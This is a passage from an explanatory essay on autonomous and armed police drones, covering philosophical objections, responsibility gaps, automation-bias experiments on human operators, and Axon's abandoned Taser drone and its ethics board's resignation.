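Even the narrow Taser rule can permit the drone to fire at the wrong person. Suppose a robber opens fire outside a shop and the security guard shoots back. Both men are shooting at people, so the drone may fire at either. The department could add an exception for anyone defending others, but then the software must work out who attacked whom. Each such exception brings back some of the judgement that the rule was supposed to replace. This is a serious difficulty for Arkin, but it doesn't refute him, because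 the drone might still make fewer mistakes than officers do.

### Rules, examples and reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that problems like the security guard's can never be completely removed. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains their first objection, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To use force properly, an autonomous weapon must replicate human moral judgement.
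2. Robots follow step-by-step instructions, so they could do this only if someone could write moral judgement out as a complete list of principles.
3. Nobody can write such a list.
4. So an autonomous weapon cannot use force properly.

Philosophers with very different moral theories support the third step. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that no one can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions. Followers of Kant need judgement to describe what they are about to do before they can test it against a principle. Philosophers called particularists doubt that general moral principles are any use at all.

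The second step is much weaker than it was. Engineers train a modern vision-language model on examples, much as a new officer learns partly by watching colleagues and being corrected. They do not write out what the model should conclude about each kind of scene. The trained model is still a program, but its billions of numbers are not a list of moral principles. So even if nobody can write down what a good officer knows, a program might still learn to make the same decisions.

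The first objection, as it stands, therefore does not apply to systems that learn from examples, but they lack an attractive feature of Arkin's governor, which could report which rule had blocked an attack. A learned system has no list of rules to inspect, so testers have to infer what it has learned from how it behaves. This is one reason the tests described earlier would have to be so large.

The source of the examples also matters. A system trained on past police shootings would learn past practice, including the mistakes, while one trained on experts' verdicts would reproduce their disagreements about hard cases.

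Engineers could combine the two approaches, using a learned system to interpret the scene and a governor to enforce fixed prohibitions. The governor would block a proposal to shoot someone the learned system had identified as a child, but it would not catch the error if that system had mistaken a child for an adult, or a frightened man for an aggressive one.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offer a second objection that would hold even if a machine always chose correctly. They think it matters morally whether someone acts for the right reasons. They imagine a racist soldier who fights in a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's race, and a sociopathic soldier who is not moved by moral reasons at all. They think something would be wrong with sending either man, even if he obeyed every rule. An autonomous weapon is like the sociopath because it cannot hold anything like a belief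 about what counts as a reason for acting.

In a police version, the man outside the shop aims a gun at the people at the bus stop, and an officer stops him with a Taser. She might have fired to save those people or because she enjoys hurting suspects. Under *Graham* the difference has no legal effect, because the test ignores an officer's motives. Purves and his colleagues reply that a police officer's intentions still matter morally, even when she is carrying out official duties. Her motive does affect how people judge her, but it is less clear that it matters to the man on the ground, who receives the same shock for the same conduct either way.

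A person subjected to force might reasonably feel more wronged if he learned that the officer had enjoyed using it. A machine doesn't enjoy anything, so it cannot insult him in that way, though its software may still be biased. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a person kills a soldier. They also ask whether the worries about machines differ from worries about human-controlled long-distance weapons. *Robots and Respect* (2016) responds to a related claim by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers, by arguing that the supposed difference from widely accepted weapons is an illusion.

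Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that the failure to act for the right reasons always counts against an autonomous weapon, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this objection. They therefore do not call for an absolute ban. If officers in a city wrongly used force on 20 people a year and machines would do so to five, the objection would have to outweigh sparing 15 people a year from wrongful force. If the machines and the officers made equally many mistakes, the objection might be enough to rule out the machines.

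This objection may not be permanent either. MacIntosh argues that robots could take part in certain Kantian elements of law and morality only if they could set their own ends and become emotionally invested in achieving them. This condition is demanding but leaves open whether a future machine could meet it, though a police department might not want a drone that set its own ends.

### Dignity, surrender and the duty to judge each person

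Christof Heyns concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement because they threaten the rights to bodily integrity and dignity. But he thought that machines could enhance human autonomy where people keep meaningful control, and that those people should then meet a higher standard of responsibility. Heyns (2017) also suggested that "autonomous weapons" might be a better general term than "lethal autonomous weapons", since police could use less-lethal versions. His concern therefore covers drones armed with Tasers as well as those with guns.

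The argument from dignity is stronger in policing than in war. Soldiers may generally attack enemy soldiers because of their side, but human rights law requires police to consider the particular person in front of them. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* calls this a duty to "individuate" the use of force. Software that shocks the man outside the shop because he resembles earlier attackers treats him as a member of a category.

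Officers also rely on categories. In Paul Taylor's experiment, most officers shot the man when he pulled out a phone if they had heard that he had a gun. A machine that had the whole emergency call and could watch him for two minutes might treat him more as an individual than an officer with half a second to decide. This is a good reply if the duty only requires attention to the facts about him, but not if it requires a decision by someone who understands what it means to injure or kill a person.

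Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School, asks in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016) how engineers should design a robot's interactions with people if it might use violence, or whether they should rule violence out. He calls this the "deadly design problem". He accepts that a system might recognise gestures such as raised hands, but thinks other parts of the legal guidelines are subtler and harder to build in. He therefore calls on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent force against people.

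Accepting surrender is partly a technical problem for a machine. The software has to recognise raised hands and stop in time. That is harder if the person has a broken arm, or is silent and still, as Phil Grenon was in his shower, but systems could get better at it.

Pleading is more complicated because a plea can give information and also ask for mercy. When the man shouts that he is holding a phone, software that understands speech could take that into account. Mercy means holding back even though the law would allow force. A department could program its drones to hold back more often, but it would choose that setting before it knew anything about him, and he could not appeal to anyone who might be moved by what he said. For people who think he is owed that chance, better speech recognition would not solve the problem.

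However, people often have no real chance to plead with an officer. The officer who shot Tamir Rice did so within seconds of arriving. A drone that can hover out of reach could give a person a minute to surrender or explain, which is more than Rice had. In this respect, officers are better than drones only if they have the time and willingness to listen.

The argument also depends on what dignity means, and Sharkey (2018) describes several competing accounts. If respecting someone's dignity means seriously considering his life and circumstances, a very good machine might come close to doing so. If it means that a person must make the decision, every autonomous weapon violates dignity by definition, but a critic still has to explain why it matters so much that a person decides.

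A Leiden thesis chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, accepts that autonomous weapons might be able to follow the rules on fighting in war, but says that people should keep making decisions that involve complex and often conflicting values. In policing, that standard would make it easier to justify a machine that stops a gunman firing into a crowd than one that confronts a sick man alone in his flat. Many police calls are closer to the second case, and some that look like the first turn out not to be.

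### Force that does not kill

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns death, but police drones would more often threaten, shock or spray people. In *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict*, Blanchard (2023) argues that a "killing paradigm" has shaped the debate, leading writers to understand every other harm by comparison with death. He starts from the row over San Francisco's armed robots, which many news reports wrongly treated as autonomous. He asks what would have followed if the police had proposed autonomous weapons, and calls for more research on goods such as freedom from domination.

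In political theory, one person dominates another if he has unchecked power to interfere with her, even if he never uses it. Suppose police keep an autonomous drone armed with pepper spray above a lawful protest. It works perfectly and never fires, but some people go home because they don't know what would set it off. Improving the drone's aim or judgement would not remove this harm.

Much the same could happen with a drone that an officer controls, or with a line of armed police. Whether the police dominate the protesters depends largely on whether courts, elected officials and the public can restrain the police. But an autonomous drone removes one possible restraint, because it can fire without an officer who is willing to do so.

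### Who answers for a wrongful shot?

The remaining argument is that nobody could fairly be blamed for an autonomous machine's mistake. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. He considers the people who designed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine itself. As the weapon becomes more autonomous, its designers and the officer control less of what it does, so it is less fair to blame them. Nobody can punish the machine. Sparrow says that blaming officers anyway would make them answer for actions "over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). He concludes that it would be wrong to send such weapons to war.

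The gap in responsibility depends on how autonomous the machine is. An expert commenting on the Dallas bomb robot for the Future of Life Institute thought the legal position was the same as if the officer had placed the explosive himself. Heyns was more cautious. Common Dreams reported that he told the UN in 2014 that any decrease in officers' personal involvement raises the question of who is responsible if things go wrong.

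Suppose an autonomous drone shocks the man outside the shop, who is holding a phone, and he hits his head on the pavement and dies. Four parties might be held responsible for his death.

| Who | When blame or liability seems fair | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | She had a clear chance to stop the shot and ignored it | Nobody was watching, or she had no time to react |
| Police chief | He skipped proper tests or used the drone in conditions it was not built for | He relied on careful tests that missed this fault |
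| Maker | It hid the error rate or sold a drone with a known defect | It disclosed the error rate and the police accepted it |
| City | It approved a dangerous policy, or the law makes it pay whoever was at fault | It was careful, and the law requires proof of fault |

A separate problem is that a police department could keep the operator mainly to take the blame. "What does a human in the loop add, and when does it fail?" discusses this.

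*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes the hardest case, in which everyone does what they reasonably can to foresee failures but the weapon still makes an unlawful attack. In that case, the right-hand column of the table would apply to all four parties.

Several writers think that institutions can close the gap. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that a military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people and can do so for robots. Police departments have a similar hierarchy. According to MacIntosh, the law professor Jens Ohlin argues that existing law is enough to decide who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do.

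A legislature could also make the city pay for every wrongful shot, whether or not anyone was careless. American law doesn't do this now. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is liable for a violation of constitutional rights only if its own policy or custom caused it. The software setting that controls when a drone fires might count as a policy if city officials approved it, which could make the city easier to sue over a drone's shot than over one officer's mistake.

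Automatic liability would compensate the man's family and give the city a reason to buy safer drones, but it would not show the family who had done wrong. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges Sparrow's claim about the machine, arguing that useful military robots would need to understand human blame and respond to it. Blaming a drone would be worthwhile if it made the drone less likely to repeat the mistake. But it would be closer to repairing the drone than to punishing an officer, and the family might not accept it as justice.

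Police can already kill someone by mistake without anyone being to blame. *Graham* protects an officer who makes a reasonable error, and a caller who reports a gun may honestly have seen one. Autonomous weapons would add to this problem. After an officer shoots someone, investigators can at least question her about her decision and may find that she acted wrongly. A drone's software records might show more accurately what it detected, but they cannot make the drone answerable for its decision.

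Legislators could fill part of this gap by requiring a named official to approve the drone's settings and accept responsibility in advance for its mistakes. That seems fairer than blaming someone afterwards for a weapon they could not control, since the official could refuse. It would work only if the official knew enough about the error rate to make a real choice.

### What would remain if machines judged well?

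Suppose a machine matched the best officers in every valid test, including tests with false reports, hidden weapons and people who could not surrender in the usual way. The objection that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules would no longer matter in practice, whatever its philosophical merits. The same would be true of the part of Asaro's case that rests on the difficulty of building legal guidelines into a robot. Arkin would be right that machines can do better than frightened people, though perhaps not by following explicit rules.

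The arguments about reasons, dignity, domination and responsibility would remain, but they are not equally strong. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a reduction in mistakes could outweigh their argument about reasons. The argument about domination applies to many armed police drones, including those that officers control. Law can settle who pays for a wrongful shot and, to a large extent, who must answer for it.

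Dignity is the hardest objection to answer with engineering. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer (2019) argue that opponents of these weapons should emphasise it because it is less open to "technological fixes". But if the machine made fewer mistakes than a person, a rule that a person must always decide would mean that police wrongly hurt more people. Someone who supports the rule on grounds of dignity has to say how many more would be acceptable. That number might reasonably be higher for a Taser than for a gun.

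None of these remaining arguments depends on machines judging badly. The third step of the common argument, that machines lack the judgement force requires, is therefore mainly a claim about performance, and it could become false. It can justify keeping the decision with a person while the tests don't exist or machines fail them. A permanent rule would need a different basis, and dignity is the most promising candidate.

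## What does a human in the loop add, and when does it fail?

People who want an operator to approve each use of force expect her to catch the machine's errors, make the moral decision, and answer for the result. She can do all of this under the right conditions, but an approval button alone doesn't create them.

Suppose the drone outside the shop carries gun-detection software, and its operator is busy with something else when an alert appears on her screen. It shows a still picture of the man with a red box round his hand and the label "armed, 91%". She has ten seconds to press "approve" or "reject".

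The person approving the shot sees the same picture that the software misread, so she may well make the same mistake. The screen doesn't show that the man has been standing there for half an hour, or let her repeat the warning in Spanish. She judges only whether the label looks right, because whoever set up the software has already decided that a probable gun is reason enough to fire. If she approves and the object is a phone, her only explanation will be that the label read "armed", but the police records will still show that a person made the decision.

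If the operator does nothing, the drone holds fire, which protects the suspect but not anyone he is about to shoot. A human check can work well, as when reviewers in Baltimore County cancelled the alert about Taki Allen.

### How often people follow a wrong machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence speaks against it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far a robot's worthless advice would sway people in a simulated drone strike. Each trial went like this:

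1. The participant saw eight aerial pictures, each for 650 milliseconds. A symbol on each picture marked the people there as enemies or civilians.
2. One picture came back without its symbol. The participant had to say which symbol it had carried, and how confident they were.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed. It disagreed in half the trials, whatever the right answer was.
4. The participant answered again.
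5. The robot repeated its view, and the participant chose whether to fire a missile.

The researchers ran 12 trials with each of 135 students in a laboratory, and then with 423 Americans online. They showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, so that people would take the task seriously. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs.

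| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identified the target correctly before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identified it correctly after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online participants did worse than chance. The robot's agreement was equally worthless, but it made people who kept their answers about 16 percentage points more confident. A drone operator might likewise feel surer of a bad decision because the software agreed with her.

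More encouragingly, people who first thought they had seen civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who first thought they had seen enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to harm someone may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold back.

The experiment made it unusually hard to resist the robot. The symbol had disappeared by the time people answered, so they could not check it, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which people did get such feedback and trusted accurate aids more than inaccurate ones. A drone operator would get some feedback, but if her software were wrong once in 300 alerts, she would mostly learn from it to trust the software.

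In a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people who received AI advice changed their answer about 20% of the time if they knew least about AI, 25% if they had a moderate background in it, and 16% if they had the most background. A short introduction to AI might therefore make operators more trusting instead of more careful, although the researchers compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone.

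These rates look much lower than Holbrook's, but they cover every trial with advice, including those where the advice matched the participant's own answer. By that measure, Holbrook's laboratory participants changed their identification in about 30% of trials.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested.

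The estimates come from the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. That probably explains much of the difference from Holbrook's results, and it suggests that operators resist bad advice better when they can check it against something. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice rounds against 52% for the public, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar, so the comparison doesn't show that military training made the difference.

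Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably exaggerates the problem. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the "rejections" seem to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

A human in the loop can fail by rejecting a machine's correct advice or by relying on the machine when it is wrong. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, errors in the automated identification system of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an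 established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

None of these experiments tested police officers with an armed drone. More broadly, most research on human oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or has no data at all, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The experiments are good evidence that automation bias exists and varies with the task, but they can't provide an error rate for police operators.

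### Rules that assume people can check

Many governments already rely on human checks on algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, proposals and official documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms, and that people mostly can't.

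An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by employing someone who approves everything. A reviewer with discretion can add more, but people often use discretion badly. London police who checked matches from a live face recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges often override software that estimates a defendant's risk, typically to detain people whose scores favored release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

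Policies that require "meaningful" oversight usually expect the person to have authority to disagree, understand the software and consider all the relevant information. Green cites studies in which explanations of the software's reasoning made people trust the software more, even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

Human oversight is hard partly because agencies usually buy software to do a task better than their staff can, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. If a detector is right 99 times in 100, its operator has to recognise the one error, which may be the case where a phone looks most like a gun.

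Some human checks do work. Green cites an evaluation which found that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by software that helps them screen reports of child neglect. He also thinks better design could help, for example by asking people to decide before they see the recommendation. But Holbrook's participants did decide first, and most still deferred to the robot when its recommendation differed from theirs.

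Green's evidence shows that a human check needs proof that it works before anyone relies on it, though it doesn't show that every check will fail. He would require agencies to publish evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using the software. For armed drones, that would mean testing the operator and the software together before the first flight.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

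An operator can fail by accepting a wrong recommendation or by refusing a right one:

wrongful uses of force = wrong recommendations of force × share the operator accepts

justified uses of force withheld = right recommendations of force × share the operator refuses

Suppose police send drones to 1,000 calls. The software wrongly recommends force at 100 of them and rightly recommends it at 200. At the other 700, it rightly recommends holding fire, and the operator agrees. If she accepts 60% of the wrong recommendations, 60 calls end in wrongful force, or 6% of the total. The table compares her with three other operators, and all the numbers, here and in the table, are invented.

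| Operator | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations refused | Wrongful force | Justified force withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| The operator above | 60% | 20% | 60 | 40 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| Checks well | 10% | 5% | 10 | 10 |

The coin prevents more wrongful force than the operator in the second row, but it also blocks justified force at 100 calls. A police department that counted only caught errors would rate the coin more highly. A good operator refuses wrong recommendations far more often than right ones, so a department has to measure both refusal rates.

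The two kinds of mistake don't always do equal harm. If an operator refuses to fire a Taser at someone who is resisting arrest but endangers nobody, officers may arrest him five minutes later, but if she refuses to stop a gunman, people may die.

The 60% is close to the rates in Holbrook's experiments. The cadets' 8% would not be a fair replacement, because that figure counts only cadets who changed a right answer to a wrong one and leaves out those who had already made the same mistake as the AI. An operator also accepts a wrong recommendation when she and the software independently mistake a phone for a gun, which is more likely if both are working from the same poor picture.

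An evaluation should also compare this result with what officers would do without the software. If they would have used force wrongly at 40 of the same 1,000 calls, adding the software and its operator raises the number to 60, even though she caught 40 of its errors.

### One operator, several drones

In August 2026 Adam Bry, Skydio's chief executive, told a conference on police real-time crime centres that one pilot per drone would not scale. According to Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026), he said a network with 15 docks might manage with 15 operators, but 168 drones would need "a gymnasium full of people". He called finding staff the main barrier to starting a programme. More than 100 agencies now have FAA permission to fly several drones per operator, though not all run large fleets.

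Police1 calls the operator's new role "mission manager". The software flies the drone, and the operator talks to officers, studies the video or manages another aircraft. This makes sense for camera drones, which Bry was discussing, because an operator who doesn't have to steer has more time to notice that what looked like a gun is a lighter.

When one operator supervises several armed drones, two may need a decision about force at the same time. Suppose she supervises *n* drones, and each needs her full attention for 5% of its flying time, at independent moments. When one drone needs her, the chance that at least one other does too is 1 − 0.95^(*n* − 1).

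| Drones per operator | Chance that another drone needs her at the same time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 15 | 51% |

The real figures would probably be worse, because emergencies cluster. Reports of a gunman might send four drones to one street.

Switching between drones also takes time. Suppose two drones need decisions within the same 20 seconds, and the operator needs five seconds to understand each scene. That leaves her five seconds to judge each case, whereas an operator who had been watching only one scene would have the full 20.

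If the software calls her in only at the moment of the threat, she also misses earlier events, which count under *Barnes*. In Redmond, the pilot was still following the group, so he saw a boy drop his replica rifle. Someone managing six drones might have been looking at another screen, and would then have depended on the software to notice.

A shortage of operators could also weaken the human check. A drone with a human in the loop has to wait while its operator is busy, and people could die during that wait in a mass shooting. A police department could hire more operators or fly fewer armed drones, but it would be cheaper to switch to a human on the loop. The drone could then fire without approval, so a busy operator would no longer prevent a wrongful shot.

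Careful checking also takes up some of the time that automation is meant to save. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Axon's Rick Smith told investors that at least half of a police department's workload could be automated. But a study of Axon's software for writing police reports found no meaningful time savings, probably in part because officers had to check and correct the drafts. The officers still felt more efficient. Similarly, an operator who feels comfortable with six drones may not be judging well.

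### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had known for weeks about the blocked filter that started the accident and had kept the reactor running. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on "human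 error".

Elish argues that the public blamed the operators much more than the people who had designed the control room or neglected the maintenance, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts that the car's system had failed to recognise her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive while the car drove itself. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given her a job at which people predictably fail.

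In a similar case, Detroit police arrested a man after a false face recognition match. According to Green, the system's suppliers blamed its human users, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet by Green's account, the chief and the suppliers had put the system into use, and the chief had himself admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

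An armed drone's operator could easily end up in the same position. *Bad, mad, and cooked* describes several ways this can happen in military teams. The operator may have to decide too fast, may be slow to step in because she has rarely had to, or may have the wrong information. All of these could apply to the operator with ten seconds and a red box. The paper also warns that taking the blame for such a death can cause moral injury, a lasting psychological harm.

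The drone operator may be the easiest person to sue, a concern that *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) documents in health care, defence and the car industry. It proposes treating blame as unfair if the job expected too much of the operator or gave her conflicting duties. An operator who must check every alert carefully and also keep six drones moving has conflicting duties.

Requiring an operator's approval can hide a responsibility gap without closing it. When a fully autonomous drone shoots the wrong person, investigators have to examine the designers and the police chief, because there is no operator to investigate. If an operator approved the shot, they may investigate only her.

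### Conditions for a real decision

Axon and others promise that a person will decide every use of force, but the promise means little unless the police can show that the person is able to decide. A department could test this in a simulator, or with the weapon disconnected, by mixing wrong recommendations from the machine with right ones and checking whether the operator rejects the wrong ones.

| Condition | Test |
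|---|---|
| Independent information | Can the operator see the live video and the call notes, and does she reject errors that the software's label repeats? |
| Enough time | Does she decide as well within the time allowed as she does with no limit? |
| Power to refuse | Is refusing as quick as approving, and free of any penalty? |
| Training | Does she refuse wrong recommendations and accept right ones, and can she still do so six months later? |
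| Limit on drones | How many drones can she supervise before her decisions get worse? |
| Record | Can an outsider reconstruct what she saw, what she knew and how long she had? |

To have independent information, the operator needs more than a close-up of whatever the software flagged. She could record her own judgement before she sees the software's label. Holbrook's results suggest that she might abandon that judgement once she sees it, so the department could add a rule that the drone fires only if her first answer was also to use force. The label could still keep her from using force by mistake, but it could not lead the drone to fire when she had first decided against it. The drawback is that the drone would sometimes hold fire when she was wrong and the software was right.

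The time an operator needs depends on the scene. The reviewers in Baltimore County took at least a minute over a single image, though they were not working against a countdown. A department should base the time limit on how long its own operators need, not on what suits the software.

Small obstacles can discourage people from rejecting a machine's suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and corrected fewer of the errors when doing so took extra effort. Some of the agencies Green describes require written reasons and a supervisor's approval before staff may override an algorithm, which makes agreeing easier. For an armed drone, it would be safer to require the extra step for approval instead, as long as it takes only a second or two.

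Training has to cover two skills. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes overseers who are experts in the subject from those trained to spot AI failures. A drone operator needs to know both when police may use force and how her software tends to go wrong, for example when it has to identify a phone in poor light. The tests also need to be fairly long. To show with about 95% confidence that she accepts fewer than 5% of wrong recommendations, she would have to refuse all of 60 wrong ones, by the rule used earlier for machines. The tests must also include plenty of right recommendations, or she could pass by refusing everything.

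The record matters for fairness as well as for learning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which is met when investigators can follow a system's behaviour back to someone who understood it and could influence it. A log containing only "approved, 21:04:17" doesn't meet this condition. A useful log would include the video as the operator saw it, the software's label, the other drones she was supervising and the options on her screen. Investigators might then find that the manager who gave her six drones was responsible.

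Some emergencies leave the operator too little time for a real decision. If a gunman is firing into a crowd and she has two seconds to approve a shot, her approval adds little to the machine's judgement. The department would then have to justify the shot mainly by how well the software performs without her, as measured by the kind of test described in "Can present AI systems tell a threat from a harmless situation?"

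## Is it enough that a person makes every decision to use force?

Human control alone does not make an armed police drone acceptable. The person in control may judge badly or carry out a bad policy, and police may use force more often once a drone makes it easy and safe. Axon promised that a person would make every decision to fire the Taser drone it announced in 2022, but most of its ethics advisers had already voted against even a small trial.

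### Axon's Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told its AI Ethics Board, a panel of outside experts, that it planned a Taser, called ION, that police could attach to a drone or a robot. The board discussed the idea for more than a year. Several members thought some uses, such as controlling protests or patrolling the border, weren't worth considering. Friedman and colleagues explain that the board designed a trial around the use it found most persuasive, in which someone is armed and an officer who can't safely get within Taser range might otherwise use a gun.

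The board wrote its safeguards first and then voted on the assumption that Axon would adopt all of them. They included these:

- A person decides on each use of the Taser, and nobody may give the drone a standing instruction such as to fire at anyone holding a gun.
- The Taser stays locked until a supervisor confirms that firing it would comply with the law and police policy.
- The operator is at the scene and, unless it would be dangerous, can see both the drone and the suspect directly.
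- Elected lawmakers approve the drone before police use it.
- Officers try to calm the situation first, unless the suspect is an imminent threat.
- Someone investigates every use and publishes a report.
- Axon can disable the drones of a department that misuses them.

Members voted eight to four against the trial. The four in favor thought that a Taser drone could greatly reduce police shootings, which kill more than 1,000 people a year in the United States, and that the safeguards made a trial in a few cities worth the risk. Some of them considered the requirement for lawmakers' approval particularly important.

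The eight accepted that the drone might save lives, but they didn't trust the institutions that would use it. Police policies work only if someone enforces them, and often nobody does. A doctrine called qualified immunity protects officers from civil suits unless they violated clearly established law, and when officers do lose, their employers almost always pay. The country also has about 18,000 police agencies, so a successful trial of the drone in a well-run one would be weak evidence of how the rest would use it. Even careful vetting of the agencies that buy it has limits, because they hire new officers afterwards. In an average year, just under 1,100 officers working in Florida had previously been fired by a police agency.

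The eight's argument has little to do with drones in particular. It applies equally to handheld Tasers and guns, which the same officers already carry under the same weak oversight, and officers would still have the guns if the drone were rejected. But a new weapon can be misused in new ways, and it would be hard to withdraw once thousands of departments owned one. The argument against the trial is stronger outside the United States, because there are fewer shootings to prevent. In the most recent year the board had figures for, police killed 11 people in Germany and three in England and Wales.

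Less than three weeks after the vote, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced that it was developing the drone anyway, now as an answer to mass shootings. A gunman had just killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The announcement, which appears in Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022), set out three laws:

1. People must make the decisions and remain accountable for them. Each operator must accept legal and moral responsibility for any decision that affects a person.
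2. Drones should save lives and use only non-deadly force. Operators who aren't in immediate danger must calm the situation whenever possible and use the least force necessary.
3. Police agencies must publish rules in advance, record every use of force by a robot, and have an oversight committee review it.

The second law is stricter than *Graham*, which requires only that force be reasonable. It also takes account of the operator's safety. The first law is less reassuring than it sounds. If the video arrives late or the aiming software follows the wrong person, the fault may be Axon's, but the operator has already agreed to take responsibility. She could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

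The plan for schools was also very different from the trial the board had rejected. Drones would probably wait behind covers in school ceilings, and remote operators would use the schools' cameras to find the attacker. Friedman and colleagues call the plan impractical, partly because mass shooters often wear body armour that can defeat a Taser and partly because a drone can't open doors, though Axon later suggested cutting an opening in every door.

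Nine of the board's twelve members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them and that the drone had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings. They also objected to the constant live surveillance it would need, which they had warned the company against for years. Axon then paused the project.

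Axon did not give up the idea of Taser drones. Four months later, its chief executive, Rick Smith, said in Police Magazine's *New Technologies from Axon and Its Partners Can Improve Active Shooter Response* (2022) that about 60% of the public supported it and 17% opposed it. Axon had asked about the drone as an alternative to sending in people with lethal weapons against a mass shooter, which probably increased support. The answers are also weak evidence of what people would think of Taser drones on ordinary calls.

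Axon replaced the ethics board with an advisory council led by one of its own executives, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes small drones and ground robots, some with a very loud "distraction" device. At the time it said it was still exploring a Taser drone but had none for sale. Nobody has run the board's trial, so neither side of the vote has been proved right.

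### Who wants to ban armed drones, and who wants to use them

The main organisations in the American debate differ over lethal weapons, less-lethal weapons and whether a ban should be permanent.

| Organisation | Lethal weapons on police drones | Less-lethal weapons on police drones |
|---|---|---|
| EFF | Ban | Ban |
| ACLU | Ban | Ban |
| Policing Project | Ban for now | Ban for now |
| Axon | No | Yes, if a person decides |

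The EFF wants cities to stop drones and ground robots from doing any bodily harm, whether with bullets, Tasers or pepper spray, or by ramming people. It thinks San Francisco's 2022 policy is too weak because the policy rules out only deadly force by robots. It also complains that companies' ethical commitments, which the companies can drop, do more than the law to keep American police drones unarmed.

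A complete ban is easy to enforce. Anyone can see whether a drone carries a Taser, while working out whether an operator had a good reason to fire one may take months. But under a ban, police couldn't use an armed drone even against Enemark's sniper.

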